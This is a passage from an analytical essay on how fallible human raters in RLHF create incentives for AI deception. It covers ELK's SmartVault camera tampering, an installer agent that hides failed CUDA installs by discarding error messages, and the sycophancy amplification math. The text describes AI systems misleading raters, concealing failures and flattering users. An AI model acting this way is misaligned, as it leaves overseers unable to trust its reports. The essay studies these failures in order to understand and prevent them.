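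*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, considers a model that has the information its evaluator lacks. Its example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with sensors and mechanical devices. An AI system operates the devices. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A second model, trained on people's judgments, predicts how good that footage would look to them. The system evaluates many sequences this way and carries out the one whose footage it predicts would look best to people.

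Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. A sequence might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond in an empty room. People would see perfect footage and approve. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. In that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone, and the problem is to get it to report this.

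The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on simple scenes in which they can tell what happened, and hope that it will also answer truthfully about scenes they can't judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce:

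- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the room and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree on simple scenes. But when a fake diamond stands on the pedestal and the footage looks normal, the direct translator answers no to the question of whether the real diamond is there, and the human simulator answers yes.

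If the people who label the simple scenes ever make a predictable mistake, the human simulator has an advantage, because it reproduces the mistake and fits the labels perfectly, while the direct translator is penalized for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this part of the problem. They suggest penalizing only answers that a person is confident are wrong, and rechecking the few labels that most influence the reporter. They think an error rate of one in a billion may be achievable with enough care.

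They worry more about what happens when the labels contain no errors but there are scenes the labelers could not label. Both reporters then fit the data equally well, and the labels don't determine which one training will produce.

Labeling harder scenes only partly solves the problem. Suppose people could think of a hundred software weaknesses in the vault. One person operates the vault, fools the observers by exploiting a weakness they didn't check for, and then labels the scene herself. Training now penalizes a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, because its answers are wrong. But training doesn't penalize a reporter that simulates an observer who checks for all hundred weaknesses, and that reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more of what the vault's AI knows, but this might cost much more than training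 that AI.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider the worst case. They reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible way for it to fail, so their examples do not show that a real network would become a human simulator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove two theorems about agents that earn the highest possible expected reward however their circumstances change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that gives the evaluator's answers, provided that the method doesn't favor some equally capable agents over others. In one example, an engineer correctly labels programs as working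 or broken. An agent trained on these labels may learn to detect broken programs, or only programs that the engineer would call broken. Either would fit the labels, and the two differ only on programs whose flaws are too subtle for her to notice.

The first theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, because an agent that earns the most reward from a mistaken evaluator has to repeat her mistakes. Real systems don't earn the most reward in all circumstances, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The second theorem shows only a risk, which a method could avoid by examining how the agent reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves. Still, the theorems support the view that the problem begins with what evaluators can't tell. More effort or honesty from the engineer would not have determined which agent she got.

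Christiano and colleagues, however, treat the evaluator's ignorance as part of the incentive problem. If the reporter turned out to be a human simulator, they write, its answers would again give the SmartVault an incentive to tamper with its sensors whenever this could fool a person. The human's limitations determine which answers the reporter gives, and the search then favors plans that exploit those answers.

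### Ratings given before training and during it

Eli Tyre opens the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* by suggesting that it matters a great deal whether people give their ratings before a system trains or while it is training. If the raters' ignorance were the whole explanation, this timing should matter little. When raters judge a system's own outputs as it learns, they penalize the misrepresentations they catch and reinforce those they miss, so accidental misrepresentation can develop into sophisticated deception. Tyre sees little systematic pressure toward deception if people instead score a fixed collection of outcomes drawn from sources such as fiction and news reports, because their scores train a reward model but never affect whatever produced the outcomes.

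He withdraws the suggestion almost at once, saying that it "just pushes the problem back one step". A system trained with the reward model can learn to exploit that model as it would have exploited the raters. For instance, a reward model trained on the rater's old verdicts will approve program A even if the rater never sees it. Fixed ratings also create another problem, since nobody corrects the reward model when the policy starts doing something new. The Pong agent that learned to prolong rallies without scoring had trained on comparisons gathered only at the start.

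The retraction applies only if developers then optimize a policy against the reward model. A system that just copies a fixed set of human answers inherits their errors but does not search for more.

A short calculation supports the other participant's claim that an approximation is harmless only if it holds everywhere. Suppose every rating lies within $\epsilon$ of true quality. Let $\hat{y}$ be the output with the highest rating and $y^*$ the output that is really best. Then

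$$R^*(\hat{y}) \;\ge\; R_{\text{human}}(\hat{y}) - \epsilon \;\ge\; R_{\text{human}}(y^*) - \epsilon \;\ge\; R^*(y^*) - 2\epsilon$$

so choosing by rating costs at most $2\epsilon$. If ratings out of ten are never off by more than half a point, the loss is at most one point. But a single worthless output that raters score at 9 can beat a genuine 8, however accurate all the other ratings are. (Large errors do less harm where both the rating and the true value are low, since a system that seeks high ratings has no reason to go there.)

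Tyre offers a counterexample from his own life. At 20 he decided to maximize the number of pages he read per day, and he drifted toward lighter, faster books simply because page count was an imperfect measure. But the example may fit the reply better than he allows. Page count could have been a fair guide among the books he was already reading but a poor one among all the books he could have chosen.

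The calculation also shows a weakness in the view that ignorance is to blame. A rater may know almost everything, but if something is searching for the highest rating, the one thing she doesn't know may still determine the result. How much she doesn't know is then a poor guide to how badly the system will fail.

Tyre later asks whether the problem would disappear if the raters were omniscient. The other participant answers that it roughly would, which is perhaps the exchange's most direct support for the view. Even then, a system could end up seeking the ratings themselves, because good outcomes and high ratings would coincide throughout training. Tyre also proposes a weaker condition, that the raters know everything the AI knows, and the answer is only "maybe".

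### Where ignorance explains the error

The three raters from the earlier example all approved a reply that accepted 14 as 15% of 80, but ignorance explains their approvals to different degrees. We can compare them by considering what each would have done if the designer had asked her to write a reply for the system to copy.

This view fits the case of the mistaken rater best. She had made the error herself before the system produced anything, so she would also have written 14. The error affects both her ratings and any examples she writes, and showing her the correct calculation would remove it.

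The biased rater knows that the answer is 12, and no fact about percentages would change her rating, so at first she seems to fit this view worst. But she finds correction rude and might well avoid contradicting the user in a reply of her own. Her bias, like the other rater's false belief, exists before the system responds, and imitation can pass it on. Calling her bias ignorance means claiming that she misunderstands her own values or underestimates the harm that agreement does. That may be true of some people, but it assumes she would reject the flattering reply if she thought about it more carefully.

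The argument from imitation fails with the deceived rater. She did lack knowledge, and the false calculation would not have persuaded her if she had been able to check it. But she had no opinion about the answer until the reply persuaded her that it was 14, and she then rewarded that error. If the designer had asked her to write the reply herself, she would not yet have believed the answer was 14, so she would have had to do the sum or admit that she couldn't.

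Program A shows both patterns. The rater would also have trusted two or three tests when writing her own programs, but her belief that this program worked was specific to it. Knowing more about testing would have prevented both errors, so ignorance is still a good explanation of her first approval.

This view explains what happens next much less well. Many false calculations could have persuaded the deceived rater, and her ignorance doesn't determine which ones she sees. The first may appear by chance, as when the robot hand moved in front of the camera. Later ones resemble it because she approved it and training then made similar outputs more common.

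## The view that fallible approval is an incentive to mislead

On a third view, the fault lies in how the rater's approval shapes the outputs she sees next. When a reward depends on the judgment of someone who makes mistakes, an AI system can earn it by causing a mistake. This can happen even if the designer asked for the right thing and the rater is honest and fairly well informed.

### Employees who echo the boss

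Economists studied this problem in firms long before RLHF. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm evaluates their performance subjectively. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* summarizes the basic model. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. The harder an employee works on the question, the more accurate his estimate becomes. The boss wants to encourage that work, but she has only a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can judge his report only by how close it comes to her estimate.

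This is a sensible way to pay him as long as he doesn't know what she thinks. Both estimates tend to fall near the truth, so a careful employee will usually land closer to hers than a lazy one. But suppose his own estimate is 100, and a remark in a meeting suggests that hers is about 112. His estimates are typically off by 10, hers are typically off by 20, and the remark typically differs from her estimate by 10. If he only wanted to be right, he would give the remark a little weight, because she knows something too, and report 102. If his pay falls with the square of the distance between his report and her estimate, the report that pays him best on average is 110.

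With independent, normally distributed errors and no other information about the number, the extra weight that he gives to the remark is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{boss}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{employee}}^2+\sigma_{\text{boss}}^2+\sigma_{\text{remark}}^2} = \frac{400}{100+400+100} = \frac{2}{3}$$

where each $\sigma$ is the typical size of an error. The remark is 12 above his own estimate, so the extra weight moves his report by 8. If the boss made no errors, the fraction would be zero, because guessing her opinion and finding the truth would be the same task. Her fallibility has no such effect if he earns a fixed salary, but then he also has no financial reason to work hard. Prendergast found that firms may do best to give up incentive pay in order to keep their workers honest.

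Even a boss who knows exactly how a worker shades his reports can't recover everything he learned. A report of 110 could come from an estimate of 100 and a remark of 112, or from an estimate and a remark that were both 110, and she can't tell which.

In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show that firms don't have to choose between effort and honesty. Under optimally designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts, the worker both works hard and reports truthfully. These contracts work without making the manager better informed, so fallible evaluation seems to reward conformity only under some ways of turning a judgment into pay. RLHF uses about the simplest contract possible, in which a higher predicted rating always earns more reward. Collecting comparisons instead of scores would not obviously solve the problem, because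 Nyman and Cummins show in *Yes Men in Tournaments* that competition for rank can lead employees to make decisions that agree too much with preconceived notions.

### An incentive to control what the rater believes

The employee wants money and knows where it comes from. An AI system may have no such wants or knowledge, so the argument needs a sense of "incentive" that doesn't assume them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides one, using diagrams of decision problems in which arrows show what affects what. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable if an optimal decision-maker's reward would be different if that variable alone were changed in a way some decision could have changed it. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

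If a system earns its reward directly from ratings, the chain is

$$\text{output} \rightarrow \text{rater's belief} \rightarrow \text{rating} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

The rater from the earlier example read a false calculation and came to believe that 15% of 80 is 14. If she had read the same reply but believed the correct answer, 12, she would have rated it lower. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on her belief.

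But the AI system would also have an incentive to influence a perfect rater's beliefs, because her ratings depend on them just as much. The only way to make a perfect rater believe that an answer is right is to give a right answer. The diagram shows that the system has an incentive to influence the rater's beliefs, but showing when a false belief would get a higher rating than a true one requires a further argument.

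Strictly speaking, the chain breaks if a finished reward model supplies the scores, because nobody reads the outputs while the policy trains. Everitt and colleagues recommend breaking such a chain for a system that chooses posts to maximize clicks, which has an incentive to change users' opinions so that they click more. Rewarding the system instead for the number of clicks predicted from users' earlier opinions removes that incentive. A reward model in RLHF doesn't offer the same protection, because the outputs had already influenced the raters whose verdicts it learned from.

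### What the rater sees and what she infers

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out when an AI system benefits from its raters' false beliefs. It considers raters who see only part of what the system does, such as a program's log but not the computer it ran on. Let $s$ be the complete history of what happened and $G(s)$ its return, the total true reward. The rater sees only a record of that history, $O(s)$. She cares about the history itself and wants what the designer wants, so any error in her judgment comes from what she believes about it.

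A belief matrix $B$ describes what she infers, with a row for each record she might see and a column for each possible history. The entry $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability she gives to history $s$ after seeing record $o$, so each row adds up to 1. These probabilities don't have to be reasonable. She values a record at the average return of the possible histories, weighted by these probabilities, and chooses between two records according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

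Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it learns the observed return

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

up to an arbitrary constant. There are then two ways to evaluate a policy $\pi$, which produces each history $s$ with probability $P^\pi(s)$:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_s P^\pi(s)\,G(s), \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \sum_s P^\pi(s)\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)$$

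$J$ is the average value of what the policy does, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is the average value of what the rater believes it did. Training selects for $J_{\text{obs}}$, and Lang and colleagues point out that direct preference optimization does too.

For any history, the rater may overestimate the return or underestimate it:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

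Writing $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$ for the averages of these errors under a policy, Lang and colleagues define two ways to go wrong relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the reference. The rater overestimates it more, and it looks better to her.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower $\bar{E}^-$ and a lower $J$ than the reference. The rater underestimates it less, but it does worse work.

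Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrated both with a childhood example in his interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. He had to clean the house but wanted to go out and play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch would be deceptive inflation. Taking a longer route through the living room with his broom, so that his parents would see him working even though they were trying to watch television, would be overjustification.

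The main theorem compares a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$ with one that is best by $J$ but not by $J_{\text{obs}}$. If each history always produces the same record, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The proof is short. For any single history at least one of the two errors is zero, so $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over histories gives

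$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Going from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ increases. This can happen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

Under the theorem, RLHF can still succeed when raters see only part of what happened, because the policy that looks best to them may also be the best. The theorem assumes unlimited data, perfect optimization and a rater whose choices follow a simple formula. Lang and colleagues consider the last assumption optimistic about people and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

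### An installer that can hide its errors

Lang and colleagues apply the theorem to an agent that installs software by typing commands. The agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. The rater reads the log. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to the CUDA command, which discards any error messages. A successful installation still appears in the log, but after a failed one, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

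The driver is worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. A failed attempt costs 5, and hiding the failure costs a further $r$, because the user may want to know about it. When the log mentions only the driver, the rater gives probability $p_H$ to a hidden failure, worth $-4-r$ in total, and probability $1-p_H$ to the agent having stopped, worth 1. She therefore values the log at $1 - p_H(5+r)$. She values a log that openly reports the failure at $-4$. Hiding the failure earns a higher rating whenever

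$$1 - p_H(5+r) > -4, \qquad \text{that is, whenever} \qquad p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

If $r = 1$, the threshold is 83%. A rater who is 80% sure that the agent has hidden a failure would still value the short log at $-3.8$ and prefer it to an honest log. The threshold is this high because hiding a failure adds little to the harm of the failure itself, and with an honest log she is certain that the agent failed. If she minded hidden failures more, so that $r = 5$, the threshold would fall to 50%.

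The table gives the average value of three policies, all of which install the driver first, when $r = 1$.

| Chance that CUDA installs | After the driver, the agent | True value $J$ | $J_{\text{obs}}$ at 50% suspicion | $J_{\text{obs}}$ at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
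| 10% | stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | tries CUDA and logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | tries CUDA and hides errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA has an even chance of installing, the agent should try to install it and log any errors. A rater with 50% suspicion scores a policy that hides errors one point higher, although its true value is half a point lower. In this case of deceptive inflation, she overestimates the hiding policy by an average of 1.5 points, the sum of those two differences. At 90% suspicion, she no longer scores the hiding policy higher, so training selects the one that logs errors.

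When the chance of success is only 10%, the agent should stop after installing the driver, but it doesn't do so at either level of suspicion. At 50% suspicion, it tries to install CUDA and hides the likely failure. At 90%, it makes the same attempt in the open, because a log that mentions only the driver now looks worse to the rater than a visible failure. This is overjustification, in which the rater no longer underestimates the agent but the true value has fallen from 1 to −2.5.

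Lang and colleagues show that if CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing, no level of suspicion makes training select the right policy. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log. Trying CUDA and hiding errors leaves the same log if the attempt fails and a much better one if it succeeds, so hiding outscores stopping however suspicious the rater is. A more suspicious rater can only change which wrong policy training selects.

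A second example reverses the problem. The agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation is silent. The agent can ask for a detailed log, but this annoys the user. Installing NumPy is worth 5 points, a failed attempt loses 1 point, and a detailed log of a success takes off 1 point. With an even chance of success, the best policy is to try NumPy with the default log, but the rater never scores that policy highest. If the rater thinks there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success, skipping NumPy scores best, because the agent gets credit for an installation it never tried. Below 30%, using the detailed log scores best.

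Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of a simulated rater and computed the best policy under each. In the CUDA example, the agent's behavior changed exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, it matched the prediction in all but four of the settings they tried. Because the simulated rater was built on the assumed formula, these results confirm the mathematics but give no evidence about how people judge logs.

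Overjustification may not always be bad. Filan observed that if he were worried about what an AI system was doing, he might be glad to accept somewhat less valuable work in order to stay informed. Such a policy is worse under the definition because $J$ covers only the value of the work. It would not be worse if the designer also included the value of being able to check the system.

### A rater who knows the policy

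In the table, the rater's suspicion is the same whichever policy produced the log. Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}} = J$ for every policy if she instead knows which policy she is rating, understands the environment perfectly and draws the correct conclusions from each log.

The installer example shows why, in the case where CUDA has an even chance of installing. If the rater knows that the agent always tries CUDA and hides errors, she can infer from a log that mentions only the driver that the attempt failed. She values that log at −5 and a success at 11, for an average of 3. If she knows that the agent always stops after the driver, she values the same log at 1. She values an agent that logs errors at 3.5. These are the true values, so she rates the best policy highest. She would rate the policies correctly even without logs, because she could work out each one's average performance.

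She sees no more of the computer than before, but her beliefs now fit the policy in front of her. Hiding errors paid because her suspicion was too low for an agent that always hid them. This suggests that limited observation does harm through mistaken expectations about how the system behaves. Correcting those expectations is hard in practice, because the policy changes throughout training and the same log deserves a different score each time. A reward model that sees only the log can't give it −5 for one policy and 1 for another. Lang and colleagues call the assumption of a rater who knows the policy unrealistic. (They also study a learning algorithm that corrects for the rater's known beliefs, which asks less of her.)

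### Whether both ignorance and optimization are necessary

In this framework, a policy can look best without being best only if the rater has mistaken beliefs and training searches for high ratings. If the rater's beliefs are always correct, $G_{\text{obs}}$ equals $G$ and training has no errors to exploit. If she rates a fixed collection of logs and nobody trains a policy on the results, she may make large errors, but no system learns to exploit them. Even together, the two conditions don't always produce such a policy. At 90% suspicion and an even chance of success, the rater still can't tell a hidden failure from an early stop, yet optimization finds the right policy. An error that raises every rating equally is also harmless, because it doesn't change which policy gets the highest rating.

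A rater can also know too little for any pattern of ratings to fix the problem. Lang and colleagues imagine three actions. The third usually produces an outcome that the rater can't distinguish from the second's, but occasionally it produces the first's outcome instead. Suppose the third action is the best. If the rater scores the shared appearance above the first outcome, training selects the second action, which produces that appearance every time. If she scores it below, training selects the first. She can't make the third action score higher than both of the others, so this failure would remain even if she understood the incentives perfectly and tried to correct for them.

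Training rewards high ratings rather than misleading the rater as such, as another of their examples shows. Suppose there are four outcomes, worth 4, −100, 3 and 2. The rater can't distinguish the first from the second or the third from the fourth, and she thinks the two outcomes in each pair are equally likely. She therefore values either outcome in the first pair at −48 and either outcome in the second at 2.5. If the action that aims for the fourth outcome occasionally ends in the disastrous second one, training selects the third outcome. That outcome is worth one point less than the best one, but the rater slightly underestimates it. Training here rewards avoiding a record that could mean disaster. It makes deception more common only when deception is the easiest way to get a high rating.

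The framework assumes that raters want what the designer wants, so it does not cover the biased rater from the earlier example. The rater knew that the user's answer was wrong, so her error was in what she valued. Deceptive inflation therefore requires ignorance, but some evaluator-limited failures can occur without it. Sycophancy can occur whether or not the person who enjoys the agreement knows that it is unwarranted.

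### Whether anything has to want approval

A natural objection is that the systems in these examples don't want approval. The employee slants his report because he wants to be paid, but the installer is a rule for choosing commands. If "incentive" implies that the system wants a better rating, the argument seems circular, because that is the conclusion that most needs evidence.

Lang and colleagues avoid this assumption. Emmons told Filan that they intended a definition "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes", in which a robot learns by trial and error whatever leads people to beliefs that raise its rating. Filan wondered whether the definition was too broad, since a robot might innocently open a refrigerator and lead some very confused person to conclude that it had cleaned the whole house. Emmons replied that the definition fits best when a policy results from an optimization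 process. If the person's odd belief had no effect on ratings, nothing in training would favor opening refrigerators.

Because the reference policy is the truly best one, a policy could also count as deceptive just for giving the rater less information, if the best policy happened to give her a lot. Emmons said that a more modest reference policy could be used instead, but he believed the theorem would then no longer hold. So "deceptive" is a technical term here and can apply to behavior that few people would call deceitful.

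Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning does not by default produce agents that want reward. He says reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose the installer happens to add the suffix that discards errors, the installation fails, and the rater prefers the resulting log. Training then makes the installer more likely to add the suffix. It may learn only a habit of adding the suffix to installation commands, and Turner sees no reason to expect it to start caring about ratings.

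Turner's argument also shows that an incentive can exist without training pressure toward the behavior. An instrumental control incentive and the theorem about $J_{\text{obs}}$ both concern optimal policies, but training reinforces only what the policy tries, or something similar. If the installer never tried discarding errors, hiding them would have a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, but training would not move toward it. A developer therefore can't conclude from the incentive alone that the behavior will appear. Turner's account still supports the basic claim of training pressure, since it explains how a deceptive habit could grow once the policy has tried it.

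In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris allow more room for motives. They treat an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns that gain or lose influence according to the behavior they produce. Several kinds of motivation could produce the highest-scoring behavior. A system might want reward for its own sake. It might have a different long-term goal and seek high scores because they help it keep its influence. Or it might have several narrower drives that together happen to produce high scores. For the installer, a drive to produce clean logs might be enough to score well.

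All three motivations would hide the same errors in training, so the ratings can't determine which one develops. That depends partly on whether training favors some motivations for other reasons, such as their simplicity. Turner expects a desire for reward to be uncommon, while Mallen and Shlegeris treat it as one of several serious possibilities.

Some researchers think deception requires intention. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues (2023) define it as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. They define belief and intention through behavior, so their definition can apply to a machine without a theory of its inner life. Roughly, a system causes an outcome intentionally if it would have been willing to act differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

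Suppose the installer learns that a display fault will hide all error messages from the rater, whichever command it uses. If it added the suffix in order to influence her, it would now have no reason to prefer that to the ordinary command, but if it has only a habit, it will keep adding the suffix. A policy that maximized $J_{\text{obs}}$ in every situation would pass this test for intention, because both commands would now earn the same rating. A policy that had only learned to add the suffix would fail, even though it might have exactly the same $J_{\text{obs}}$ in its training situations.

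This makes the assumption of perfect optimization more important than it looks. When there are only two packages to install, a fixed habit can be optimal. But if the logs, tools and raters keep changing, a policy can stay optimal only by adjusting to what each new rater will believe. The impossibility theorems of Friedl and colleagues rest on a similar assumption. Assuming optimal behavior across more varied situations comes closer to attributing a motive, at least in the behavioral sense that Ward and colleagues use.

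The table separates claims about the installer that follow from training pressure from those that need something more.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The agent hides errors more often as training continues | Training pressure, provided that it sometimes tries hiding them and this raises its score |
| It hides errors from a new rater who sees the same kind of log | Training pressure, if the habit carries over |
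| It stops hiding errors once it learns that hiding them no longer affects the rating | A motive, unless training included similar cases |
| It finds an unfamiliar way to hide a failure that the usual suffix would not cover | Usually a motive, though a broad drive to produce clean logs might be enough |
| It tries to take control of its raters so that they approve everything | A motive that extends well beyond the task |

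Yudkowsky makes the last claim in his argument about maximizing ratings, but the mathematics of $J_{\text{obs}}$ alone does not support it. The first claim needs much less support. A developer can test it on a particular system by comparing how often the system hides errors before and after training, without first determining the system's goals.

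## Whether optimization adds errors the raters did not already make

If ignorance alone explained these failures, a system trained on people's approval should repeat their mistakes about as often as they make them. If approval also acts as an incentive, training should make some mistakes more frequent than that and might add new ones that nobody was making. Researchers can calculate these different error rates in simple cases and measure them in real systems.

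An error is inherited if the system makes it about as often as the people or the model it learned from, amplified if training makes it more common, and new if it was practically absent before training. Sycophancy is the best-studied example, because a user who states a false belief gives the system a clear choice between agreeing and correcting her.

### How training reweights a model's answers

For a fixed reward, a single policy strikes the best balance between scoring highly and staying close to the base policy, and Shapira and colleagues start from its formula:

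$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]$$

Idealized training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates the resulting policy.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects the user 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer then gets a reward $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ higher. For simplicity, suppose all agreeing answers have the same reward, and so do all correcting answers. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 3 to 7. Training multiplies those odds by $1.5^\beta$, so at $\beta = 1$ they become 4.5 to 7, a 39% chance of agreeing.

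The table gives the share of agreeing answers as optimization gets stronger, for this case and two variations on it.

| Optimization strength $\beta$ | Base policy agrees 30%, raters prefer agreement 60% of the time | Base policy agrees 1%, raters prefer agreement 60% of the time | Base policy agrees 30%, raters prefer correction 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 1% | 30% |
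| 1 | 39% | 1.5% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 7% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 37% | 0.7% |

A policy that copied the raters' choices would agree 60% of the time. The optimized policy passes that rate at a $\beta$ of about 3.1 and reaches 96% at $\beta = 10$. The raters' own error rate can't account for the difference.

The comparisons would show the same 60% whether every rater leans slightly toward agreement or 60% of raters always prefer it and 40% never do. In the second case, the 40% who never made the mistake still get a system that makes it almost every time.

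Optimization can also reduce errors, as the last column shows. If raters prefer the correction by the same margin, agreement falls below 1%, even though these raters choose the wrong answer 40% of the time. In this simple case, the raters' majority determines the direction of the change and optimization determines its size. This is a good argument for the ignorance view, since a modest improvement in the raters would reverse the outcome. But the raters' knowledge alone would not be enough to predict 96% in one case and 0.7% in the other.

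A base policy that almost never agrees moves little under weak optimization. Shapira and colleagues point out that the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the base policy's rate of agreement, and infer that a base policy confident in its own knowledge effectively eliminates the amplification. That is true at $\beta = 1$, where agreement rises only from 1% to 1.5%. By $\beta = 10$ it has reached 37%, so a low starting rate delays amplification more than it prevents it. (The values of $\beta$ are not comparable across systems, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.)

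### Averages and rare answers

Rewards usually vary among agreeing answers and among correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove a theorem that covers this general case. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer shows some behavior and 0 if it doesn't. For any $\beta$, training changes the frequency of the behavior by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

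The covariance is positive if answers that show the behavior get more weight, on average, than answers that don't. In the 60% example, with $\beta = 1$ and the reward for a correction set to zero, the covariance is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (1.5 - 1) = 0.105$ and $Z$ is $0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.7 = 1.15$. Agreement therefore rises by $0.105/1.15$, or about 9 percentage points.

When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so sycophancy rises on a prompt if the base policy's agreeing answers have a higher average reward than its correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. In the example, this approximation gives a rise of $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.41$, or about 8.5 points, which is close to the exact result.

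Average scores are a poor guide under strong optimization, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few very high scores. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, but one in ten is so persuasive that it scores 5. Correcting answers then average 1 and agreeing answers average 0.5. If 30% of answers agree before optimization, agreement falls to 29% at $\beta = 0.1$, as the averages would lead one to expect. At $\beta = 1$ it rises to 71%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are the persuasive kind. A developer who compared only average scores would expect this reward model to reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove the point with the reverse case, in which a few highly rated corrections eventually win.

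Best-of-$N$ selection applies similar pressure without further training. The system draws $N$ answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest reward. Let $U(y)$ be the fraction of the base policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. If there are no ties, the frequency of a behavior changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

so an answer's rank takes the place of its exponential reward. In the 60% example, where the reward is constant within each type, the system agrees whenever at least one of the $N$ answers agrees. The chance of that is $1 - 0.7^N$, which is 51% for two answers, 76% for four and 94% for eight. The size of the raters' preference makes no difference here. If they preferred agreement 51% of the time and the reward model learned this exactly, selection would produce as much sycophancy as it would with raters who preferred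 agreement 99% of the time.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also treats RLHF as an exponential reweighting, as part of an economic theory of when to build preferences into a prediction system. He concludes that RLHF can amplify the damage when the learned reward departs from true quality. In his analysis, even a good reward makes the system less useful for other purposes, because it concentrates the system on one fixed set of preferences.

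### How a preference becomes a reward gap

Raters do not prefer agreement by the same margin in every comparison. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure bias by averaging over mixed pairs, in which one answer $y_1$ agrees with the user's false belief and the other, $y_0$, corrects it:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, the mean reward gap equals $B$ exactly.

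$B$ averages log-odds rather than votes, so agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons with corrections, yet $B$ is about $-0.09$. Very weak optimization would slightly reduce agreement. But by $\beta = 1$, training has almost eliminated the absurd answers, and agreement has risen from 30% to 37%.

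People's choices never fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Shapira and colleagues show that the mean reward gap still favors agreement if

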